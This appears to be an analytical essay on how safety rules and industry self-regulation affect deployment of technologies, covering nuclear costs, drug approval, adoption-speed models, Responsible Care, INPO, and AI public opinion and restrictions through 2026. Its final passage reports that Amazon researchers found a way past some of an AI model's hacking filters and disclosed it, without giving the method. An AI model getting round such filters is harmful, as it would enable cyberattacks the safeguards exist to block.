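Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase in nuclear plant construction costs came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than the reactor and its parts. A government cost database listed many causes, including new safety rules, designs that changed during construction, managers preoccupied with inspectors, and low morale. These causes are connected. For example, if a rule changes halfway through a project, engineers have to redraw the plans while the workers wait.

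Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to work out why the cost of constructing a nuclear reactor's containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute roughly 30% of the rise to safety staff and inspections that interfered with work on the site, about 40% to other declines in productivity, and about 30% to changes in design and engineering practice.

The 30% attributed to safety is probably too low for this building, because some of the design changes were also for safety. The newer containment helps cool the reactor in an emergency without relying on operators, but its steel shell is five times as thick. But 30% could be too high for the whole plant, because the direct costs of the containment building were only 3% to 4% of the total in 1976 and 1987, and few other parts of a plant face such strict safety requirements.

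Poor management clearly mattered too. In one set of interviews, construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools and materials, worked in overcrowded areas or had to wait for other crews. At two recent American projects, workers installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than expected under the industry's guidelines.

Some of the rules were responses to real failures. A Cato Institute article on nuclear costs cites a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which burned a room full of cables. It adds that in the worst cases, changing standards forced builders to redo work halfway through construction. A utility that knows about a rule before it starts building pays for the extra equipment. If the rule comes later, the utility also pays to tear out finished work, plus interest while it does so. This favours early safeguards,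 provided that regulators don't change them later.

### Whether reactors became expensive everywhere

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. Costs rose much more slowly in many other countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell continuously. American rules could therefore be the main reason costs rose so much in the United States.

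Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that the comparison leaves out interest, relies on French figures that omit €33 billion of a €106 billion total, and counts small early reactors that are a poor guide to modern ones. South Korea is the only country where costs fell in the modern era, and its figures come from the national nuclear utility, without an independent audit. The critics also complain that nobody could check the data, but the Breakthrough Institute now provides it for download in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

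The critics are right that reactors became more expensive in most countries. But adding interest would probably make the American record look even worse by comparison, because American projects had such long delays. Neither side measured how strict each country's safety rules were. South Korea began by importing large reactors already developed elsewhere, and a single company designs, builds and runs its plants. Its success may therefore have little to do with lighter rules. In the United States, one Florida reactor took only six years to build during the worst period, so federal rules alone did not make a long delay inevitable.

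The timing also suggests that accidents alone don't explain the rise in nuclear costs. Lang (2017) finds in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* that costs stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s, mostly before Three Mile Island. The accident then raised costs further for plants already under construction, which were about a third of the American fleet, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*.

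### The drug law that followed thalidomide

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960, mostly in Europe. The FDA had kept it off the American market under an existing rule requiring companies to show that a drug was safe. Congress still responded to the disaster with a stricter law, the Kefauver–Harris Amendments of 1962. The law also required companies to prove that a drug worked, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety.

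In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an estimate of what the law had cost. He counted the new drugs that companies introduced each year:

| Period | Drugs with a new active compound, per year | Other new drugs, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39 | 303 |
| 1955–58 | 42 | 352 |
| 1959–62 | 44 | 239 |
| 1963–66 | 17 | 120 |
| 1967–70 | 15 | 69 |

The number of drugs with a new compound fell by about 60%. Peltzman also used earlier data to forecast how many would have appeared without the law, and *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) reports that this gave the same result. He found little evidence that the share of new drugs that were ineffective had fallen. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic summary, adds that the law doubled the cost of developing a drug. It estimates a net harm of $300 million to $400 million a year from illness and death that the missing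 drugs could have prevented.

The forecast assumes that companies would have kept finding drugs as easily as before, but they may already have made the easier discoveries in the 1940s and 1950s. Thalidomide could also have made companies and doctors more cautious, regardless of what Congress did. The figures in the table's second column had already fallen by a third before the law took effect. A simple count also gives a minor variant of an old medicine the same weight as a cure.

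Other economists tried to separate the law's effect from these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, where companies had access to the same science but worked under different rules. Research became less productive in both countries, but the decline was steeper in the United States. The law therefore probably caused a large part of the American decline, but not all of it.

Between 1963 and 1973, the FDA approved none of the new drugs for high blood pressure that appeared in Britain, according to a Cato Institute article on drug regulation. New managers in the responsible FDA division later cleared the backlog without any change in the 1962 law. How officials apply a requirement can therefore matter as much as its content.

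Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Hooper and Henderson, who call the loss of later drugs a worse disaster than the birth defects. They may be right, but Peltzman did not measure whether proof that drugs work made the public more willing to accept new ones. If the law did nothing for public trust, the loss was very large. At the 5% discount rate in the first section's model, a rule that permanently halves a technology's benefit does as much damage as a 14-year delay.

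### Who can afford approval

Suppose approval costs $50 million. A company that expects to earn $1 billion from a drug will pay it, while one that expects $40 million from a drug for a rare disease will give up. Small firms and products for small markets therefore disappear first, and the remaining companies face less competition. Peltzman estimated that weaker competition after 1962 cost American consumers an extra $50 million a year. The exemption that the FDA gave most modified crops in 1992 spared their developers much of this kind of cost.

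Lowering regulatory barriers can bring competitors back. *Peltzman Revisited* examines generic medicines, which are copies of existing drugs. After a 2017 law made them easier to approve, many more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Cheap copies reduce the reward for inventing new drugs, but the paper estimates that consumers gained more from the lower prices than they lost from reduced innovation.

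Having few firms can also make a technology less safe. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) points out that regulators can respond to a newly discovered harm more easily if developers have kept several designs in development. He cites research showing that military needs shaped the early choice of nuclear reactor designs, which made reactors less safe and efficient than they could have been. An expensive approval process can keep out a safer design along with the dangerous ones.

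### What makes a requirement reversible

American officials relaxed the rules on gene research within a few years, but British ministers never raised the tremor limit. Both rules were based on measurements, but new evidence leads to a looser rule only if someone has to act on it. The American committee regularly had to vote on proposals for change, while British ministers had set neither a date for reviewing the tremor limit nor a test that a company could pass to have it raised.

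Drug approval illustrates how safety requirements can slow deployment. Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within a fixed period. That year, Congress changed the law so that companies had to wait for the agency's approval. Fear of blame already gave regulators a reason to delay, and the new law removed the time limit that had counteracted it.

In 1992 Congress partly restored the pressure on the FDA to decide on new drugs. It let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. By the end of the decade, a typical review took about one year instead of two. The FDA could still reject a drug, and companies still had to prove that their drugs worked, so the fees shortened the review but not the years of trials before it. A deadline can also tempt officials to approve a drug before they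 have finished examining it.

The fee law expires every five years unless Congress renews it, so lawmakers regularly get a chance to fix what isn't working. But an expiry date on a developer's permit makes investment riskier, which is why Biogen objected to yearly permit renewals in Cambridge.

### The economic case for going slowly

Delay also has benefits if people learn about a danger in the meantime. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out how fast a society should adopt a technology that speeds up economic growth but might prove disastrous.

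Their model divides the economy into sectors, each of which can switch to the new technology. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. If one happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. People learn only by waiting, so each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. A sector should switch once

yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector is stuck

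Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if one is going to happen, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In the paper's example, these values start at 20%, 5% and 50%, so the yearly gain has to exceed 0.5% of the possible loss. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, so a yearly gain of 0.2% of the possible loss is enough. Sectors where a disaster would do less damage switch first.

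Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the damage grows along with the technology. At a discount rate of 4%, the present value of permanent damage is about 71 times its first-year amount if the damage grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%.

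These waits are long partly because the example assumes the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing. In the slower-growth case, the equations imply that even the safest sectors should wait about 18 years, by which time the new technology is only 11% better. A technology that started out much better would justify switching sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that regulation, or anything else that prevents misuse, can make faster adoption the best choice.

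In this model, companies adopt the technology too quickly without intervention because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could slow them down, and so could a rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until people know more but lets other sectors use it.

### Harms that appear only in use

Gans challenges the assumption that people learn by waiting. If a technology's harms appear only when people use it, adopting it slowly also delays learning about them. A laboratory can test a drug, but it may not show how students will change their habits once everyone has a chatbot, or how a social media algorithm will affect its users over time.

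Using AI can be worthwhile even if the first use has a negative expected value, provided people can stop when they learn it is harmful. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 35% chance that it also does harm of 4 in each period. Using it for one period has an expected value of 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4. But if everyone uses it in the first period, they find out whether it is harmful and can stop if it is. There is a 65% chance that it is safe and brings another benefit of 1 in the second period, worth 0.9 today if people discount that period by a tenth. This adds 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.585, so the whole plan is worth about 0.19. If nobody could stop using it, the plan would have an expected loss of 0.76.

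Gans compares adoption in the first period with what would be best if no learning were possible:

| How people learn | If they can undo adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down; pessimists may try some adoption |
| In the laboratory or by waiting | No change | Optimists should slow down; pessimists should not change |

In the table, reversibility matters as much as the kind of learning. But the model assumes that full use reveals any harm by the end of the first period. A harm that takes twenty years to appear would go unnoticed until then, however many people used the technology, and by that time they might depend on it.

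### Newer models of the best speed

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning through use with learning by waiting. They study a company that gains more than society does if a technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly. The regulator knows no more than the company, and may not know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. They prove that the regulator best guards against the worst case by capping the technology's scale and raising the cap as reassuring evidence arrives. The company may expand more slowly than the cap allows, and in the model, allowing this never makes society worse off.

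Such a cap is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. This partly answers the worry that rules never loosen, but only if the regulator wants what is best for society. An official who fears blame might leave the cap where it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the cap should be. They think the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

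Waiting may also give researchers time to make a technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe and the length of delay when nobody knows how productive safety research is. In its main scenario, the most capable model without protection would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take at least 17 months if a company devoted all its computing power to it. The scenario allows 30 months for development, so the regulator can keep both promises unless safety research is much less productive than assumed.

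A company can reduce risk and still deploy AI by doing safety research first and then repeating its original development schedule. Because computing power keeps growing during the wait, a company that starts a year late can match its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In a cautious version of this plan, the estimated chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. They also lose all the value of the first two years, and a company short of money might not survive those years. The risk figures are based on the judgments of one forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not on measurements.

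A technology can also spread too fast for workers, even if it is safe. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy with limited retraining places. If most AI adoption takes 4.4 years instead of 14.6, the same number of people lose their jobs, but the queue for retraining is longer, and the share of displaced workers who give up and leave the labour force for good rises from 8% to 26%. AI would have to raise labour productivity by 7.2% for the faster transition to be worthwhile. More retraining places would usually lower that figure, so governments could reduce the harm without slowing the technology. If public hostility to AI is largely about jobs, as Amodei suggests, expanding retraining might also do more to prevent a backlash than further testing of the models.

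Safety requirements sometimes delay deployment less than they seem to, because the companies buying AI would have waited anyway. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) shows that when a company expects much better AI soon, it may do best to run a small trial now and postpone full deployment. This is most likely if replacing an early system with a later one would be hard. A safety review during such a trial might hardly delay full deployment.

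## When self-regulation heads off legislation

Safety laws can be very expensive for an industry, and governments rarely loosen them. An industry that expects such a law can therefore benefit from adopting cheaper measures of its own first. This heads off legislation if the measures are strong enough that the industry's opponents no longer find a law worth pushing for. The biologists who met at Asilomar were partly trying to avoid legislation in this way.

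### How much safety it takes

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treat politics as something citizens have to pay to enter. People who want a law must find each other, raise money, learn about the problem and lobby. In the model, firms first choose how much safety to provide voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to organise, and if they do, the two sides lobby over a law. Citizens organise only if

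value of the law − value of what firms already do > cost of organising

Firms can anticipate when citizens would organise to push for legislation, so they regulate themselves just enough to make organising not worthwhile. This resembles the way a company usually keeps a competitor out of its market by making entry unprofitable, except that the firms keep citizens out of politics by making them better off.

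Suppose a law would require safety level 10, each level is worth 1 to citizens, and organising costs 4. If firms do nothing, citizens can gain 10 by spending 4, so they organise. If firms adopt level 5, a law would still add 5, which is more than it costs to get. At level 6 it would add only 4, and citizens have no reason to bother. Firms therefore choose level 6 and avoid the last four levels. Small changes to the example alter the answer a good deal:

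| Situation | Lowest voluntary level that heads off the law |
|---|---|
| Organising costs 4 | 6 |
| Organising costs 1 | 9 |
| Organising costs 4, but a campaign has only an even chance of success | 2 |
| Organising costs 4, and an accident doubles the value people put on each level | 8 |
| Citizens have already organised | 10 |

The last row shows why timing matters. Once citizens have organised, giving up won't recover the time and money they have spent. They would still gain from a law if companies volunteered anything less than level 10, so no lower level heads off legislation. This fits the European dispute over genetically modified crops, which stricter rules failed to end. But real campaigns need new money every year. If continuing a campaign costs 1, level 9 would be enough to end it.

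When firms head off the law, the public gets safety level 6 instead of level 10. In the example, citizens are no worse off overall, because organising to win the law would have taken effort equivalent to four levels of safety. In practice, the people who would have organised are often not the people at risk. A family living beside a chemical plant loses four levels of safety and gains little when a campaigner is spared the effort. The voluntary level also depends on how hard it is to organise. If the people at risk are poor or scattered, firms can head off a law by offering very little safety, however dangerous the technology is.

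The example also assumes that citizens can see what firms are doing. If they can't, a firm could stop at level 3 and advertise level 6, at least until an accident exposed it.

### Do voluntary measures reduce the demand for laws?

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested their model on American companies' releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms reduced their releases when membership increased, as the model predicts, since people who already belong to a group can organise more easily. But conservation groups can also sue polluters, embarrass them in the newspapers or press officials to enforce existing laws, and firms might have cut pollution for any of these reasons rather than to avoid new legislation. The result also can't show that the cuts prevented a law.

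Experiments come closer to showing that. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested how voters, activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect on activists is surprising, since they might be expected to see through such programmes. But reading about a programme is different from living with one for ten years. People in the 2025 survey on AI policy also generally preferred public regulation to self-regulation, so a voluntary programme may weaken demand for a law without ending it.

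Self-regulation was most effective at heading off legislation when every company in the industry joined. A careful firm therefore can't easily do this alone and has to persuade its competitors to take part.

### Shared reputation and free riding

Firms have good reason to worry about their competitors' conduct. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) collects examples from several industries. When a drug company recalled a product, the combined share value of 50 rivals fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall, although a rival's recall ought to bring in customers. Governments sometimes punish a whole industry too. American officials couldn't tell which companies had filled many toxic waste dumps, so they charged all chemical producers a cleanup fee.

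Shared reputation leads to free riding, in which a firm benefits from other firms' safety spending without paying for its own. Suppose a safety measure costs a firm 3 and saves its industry 10 by protecting everyone's reputation. In an industry of ten equal firms, a firm that pays for the measure gets back only 1, so none will adopt it voluntarily, even though they would all gain if they all did. A firm with 40% of the industry would get back 4 and might pay even if nobody else did.

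A trade association can try to solve this by making safety a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash, who studied such codes, points out that firms can get many of an association's benefits, such as lobbying, without joining. She finds that associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government already distrusted. These codes therefore tend to come late, when opponents may already have organised.

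Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses two dangers of industry self-regulation besides free riding. Poor performers may join an industry association to hide among better ones (adverse selection), and members may stop trying because the association's reputation protects them (moral hazard).

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In the industry's own polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies.

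The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its six codes, which contained more than 100 practices in areas such as preventing pollution, handling emergencies and dealing with neighbours. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how little force these codes had. A company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much, and might comply by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress, and nobody outside had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes, partly because competition law limits how far rivals can punish each other.

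King and Lenox examined 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, using the reports of toxic releases that American factories must file. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for a plant of its size and product type.

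As the free-riding example would suggest, the companies that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, and so had the most to lose from a bad reputation. They also polluted more than similar companies. After joining, they improved no faster than other firms, and in some comparisons more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, but that comparison is weak because it depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The rest of the industry began improving faster in the 1990s, while members kept improving at their old pace.

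Members were still getting cleaner. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that the industry's total releases, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency. Members may also have reported their releases more honestly than other firms, or have already made the easiest cuts. But if Responsible Care had been making its members much cleaner than their competitors, the study should have found some sign of it.

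Barnett and King instead studied how much an accident at one chemical company hurt the others. They looked at 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, excluding Bhopal. For each, they measured how far other chemical companies' share prices moved over the next five days, after adjusting for movements in the overall stock market.

| Period | Typical fall in the shares of other firms in the same line of business |
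|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

A fall of 1.1% after another company's accident is large, since the companies that had the accidents lost only about 1% themselves over the whole period.

The improvement came almost entirely from accidents at member companies doing less damage to other firms. Before Responsible Care, these accidents hurt other firms' shares more than accidents elsewhere did, and afterwards the difference disappeared. But when another company had an accident, members' shares were no better protected than non-members'. Companies could therefore free ride, getting the same benefit without paying for the programme. Membership still grew, from 130 chemical producers in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

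Barnett and King think the programme worked through communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, spent millions on advertising and helped each other respond to emergencies. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his old fears about it and that the company's openness mattered a great deal to him. Neighbours learn less from a small accident if they already know what a plant does and what might go wrong. But Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated, so their explanation remains a plausible guess.

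The share-price evidence is also weaker than a sample of 30,751 observations would suggest, because each accident supplies hundreds of them, all from the same few days. One piece of unrelated news about chemicals could have moved all those shares at once. Judging by the number of observations in each period, only about 16 of the accidents happened between Bhopal and Responsible Care, and about four before Bhopal.

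New laws may also have calmed investors. In 1986 Congress required companies to disclose their toxic releases, and in 1990 it ordered new rules on preventing chemical accidents. Responsible Care began too late to affect the first law and did not head off the second. Once Congress had acted, investors had less reason to fear that the next accident would bring another law. That could explain why accidents hurt other firms less in the 1990s, but not why the change was concentrated in accidents at member companies.

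The two studies are compatible. Responsible Care seems to have protected the industry's reputation without making its members reduce pollution any faster than their competitors. In the earlier example's terms, the firms made themselves look closer to level 6 without clearly moving there. That helps deployment as long as nothing exposes the difference. But the studies measured different things, and King and Lenox did not look at accidents. Members could have become better at preventing explosions even though their everyday pollution fell no faster. That omission matters because accidents cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Responsible Care in the Chemical Sector*.

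The association later made the programme stricter, and by 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. If so, outsiders were able to improve the programme because the government had made companies publish their pollution figures.

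### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its founding chairman said that each operator had become "a hostage of each other licensee". Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously, so none can free ride by staying out.

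INPO describes its methods in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May 2026. Its teams evaluate each plant about every two years. A full review involves 18 to 25 experts, including staff from other utilities, who watch the operators respond to simulated emergencies and examine areas ranging from maintenance to leadership. INPO gives the plant a score from 1 to 5 and reports the results to the utility's chief executive in person.

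When a utility gets a bad evaluation, the chief executives of the other utilities put pressure on it, because an accident there could hurt them all. INPO also sends its evaluations to the industry's shared insurance company, and they affect what each utility pays for insurance. If a utility still won't act, INPO can go to the utility's board of directors and eventually suspend its membership. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

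The NRC backs all this with its power to close a plant. If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. King and Lenox mention two cases in which INPO chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had no comparable regulator ready to act on its findings.

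INPO did not start with this authority. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describe how some members challenged the organisation in its first five years. Senior executives then reviewed it and gave it more power. They might well have weakened it instead if they had been less afraid of another accident.

American reactors have become more reliable. They produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s, so the same reactors now generate about 50% more electricity. INPO also reports that workers' radiation doses and accident rates are near record lows. But emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024, and INPO says the industry is struggling to meet its goal of halving the number of serious equipment and operating failures.

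It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's own trade association, also credits the utilities' safety culture, a strong regulator and rules that focus on the largest risks. Utilities also had a commercial motive to improve, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Every utility joined INPO, which prevents free riding but also means researchers can't compare members with non-members the way King and Lenox did for chemicals.

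Everyday performance may not reveal much about the risk of a disaster either. The oil company BP reported that its injury and spill rates had fallen by about 75% since 1999. Over the same period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 in 2010. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the official report on the blowout, explains that BP had focused on preventing ordinary workplace injuries and neglected the systems that prevent explosions. INPO evaluates those systems directly, but it can miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through most of the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

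The United States has had no severe reactor accident since 1979, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by POGO, a group that campaigns against government misconduct, quotes an NRC commissioner who said in 1985 that the commission put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50%. If that estimate was right and the risk never changed, the chance of going 40 years without one was about 25%.

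The same report accuses the NRC of giving in to the industry and letting it regulate itself. INPO may have headed off some regulation. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the NRC considered stricter rules on how utilities organise and manage their plants in the early 1980s, while the industry was setting up its own bodies to handle this. But the NRC added many other rules after Three Mile Island. The industry founded INPO after the accident and after a large anti-nuclear movement had formed. The model predicts that voluntary measures could no longer prevent a law by then.

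INPO also did little to win over the public, because it doesn't campaign for nuclear power and keeps its evaluations secret so that plant staff will speak frankly. It probably reduced harm, but few people outside the industry have heard of it, whereas Responsible Care reassured people without clear evidence that it had reduced harm. INPO may have kept existing reactors running by preventing another accident, but it did not persuade utilities to build new ones.

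After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Oil Spill Commission considered whether oil companies should create a body like INPO. It wanted the industry to police itself as "an important supplement to government oversight", Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports. Copying INPO would have been difficult because offshore drilling involves many competing companies and their contractors, and BP, Transocean and Halliburton all made serious mistakes on the same well. When the commission reported, the United States had only 26 nuclear utilities with 66 sites, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. Most also faced little competition when they founded INPO, so they could share information without helping a rival.

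The commission also concluded that the offshore industry would not reduce the risk of accidents enough without effective government oversight. King likewise finds that effective self-regulation in general relies on the threat of government regulation, or on pressure from campaign groups, to discipline its members. He also finds that the more successful programmes often have outsiders check compliance. If an industry heads off a law so successfully that nobody expects one any more, its members lose one of their main reasons to keep their promises.

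## AI from 2023 to 2026: safeguards, public opinion and new restrictions

The leading AI companies began publishing voluntary safety policies in 2023, before AI had caused any accident on the scale of Bhopal or Three Mile Island. The chemical and nuclear industries organised themselves on safety only after those disasters, so AI is a rare chance to see what happens when an industry starts earlier. Three years is a short period to judge by, but governments and voters have already restricted AI in several ways.

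### What Americans dislike about AI

Pew Research Center has polled Americans about AI since 2021. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" leaves them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both (*American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026).

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
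| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew's 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn tasks people usually do. Concern hardly changed when Pew dropped this description in 2022, so the change in wording doesn't explain the later rise in concern.

Almost all of the rise came in the first half of 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before the December 2022 survey, so many people were trying a chatbot for the first time. In the same months, prominent researchers called for a pause in large AI experiments, and then researchers and company leaders warned that AI might cause human extinction. The poll can't separate the effect of the products from that of the warnings. But concern has barely changed since, although the warnings continued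 and the incidents became more serious. In June 2026, while a government order was keeping two of Anthropic's models offline, concern was only two points higher than a year earlier, a difference that could be due to chance.

Overall concern about AI has held steady, but it has risen among younger adults and fallen among older ones. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* shows that concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Young adults have also become more worried about work. Among all adults, 71% now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

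*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate Pew survey from February 2026, in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. About 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure. Two-thirds had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

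Safeguards could answer some of these complaints better than others. A staged release slows things down, and an outside audit might make a company's promises more believable, but neither would save anyone's job. Disliking AI hasn't stopped people from using it. About half of American adults now use chatbots, compared with a third in 2024, though Pew changed that question too. As with genetically modified food, concern affects deployment most when people can act on it together.

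### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, the industry lost 40 of 41 local votes on data centres. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 of the measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Five Ohio communities banned data centres outright, and four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. A measure in Wisconsin requires voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects.

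Opposition to data centres is widespread, although the score of 40 to 1 exaggerates it somewhat, because campaigners put measures on the ballot where they expect to win. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of people in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. A campaigner cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) said that several of the Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote. The movement also grew quickly. An April version of Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local measures for the year, although many communities had not yet settled their ballots.

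Voters worried about data centres' demand for electricity, water and land, and about noise from their cooling systems and generators. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) also describes anger over utility bills and pollution. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) finds that concerns about electricity rates, water and jobs cut across party lines. Some of the anger is about fairness. In Texas, a tax exemption for data centres may cost the state $3.3 billion, and an organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural people resented the exemption while officials were closing their schools for lack of money.

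No safeguard on an AI model could fix these harms, but developers can reduce them in other ways, such as paying for new power lines, using less water or building farther from homes. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise residents' bills. The November results suggest that such promises came too late, were too little known or were not believed, but nobody has tested which explanation is right.

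Opinion of AI itself could still affect opposition to data centres indirectly, because a resident who thinks AI will harm society has less reason to put up with a noisy building that runs it. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing opposition to data centres with opposition to factories that use as much power and water and bring as few jobs. If data centres met much more opposition, distrust of AI would be a likely reason, and safer models might then reduce the opposition a little.

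Some of the new restrictions could last. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres from the city by 10,321 votes to 1,362. The ban stays in force unless voters reverse it, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. One city's ban has little effect on AI as a whole because developers can usually build in another town, but statewide limits would matter more. The incoming governor of Georgia, one of the main centres of data centre construction, has called for a statewide pause, and Maine's new governor has taken the same position. If several large states paused construction, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, and AI would spread more slowly even without any law about models.

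### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted a leading AI model for the first time. The model was made by Anthropic, the company that had talked most about safety. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release without safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to everyone else, with automated filters that block requests related to hacking.

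Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past some of Fable's filters and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the government heard about it almost by accident. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials suggested that he tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

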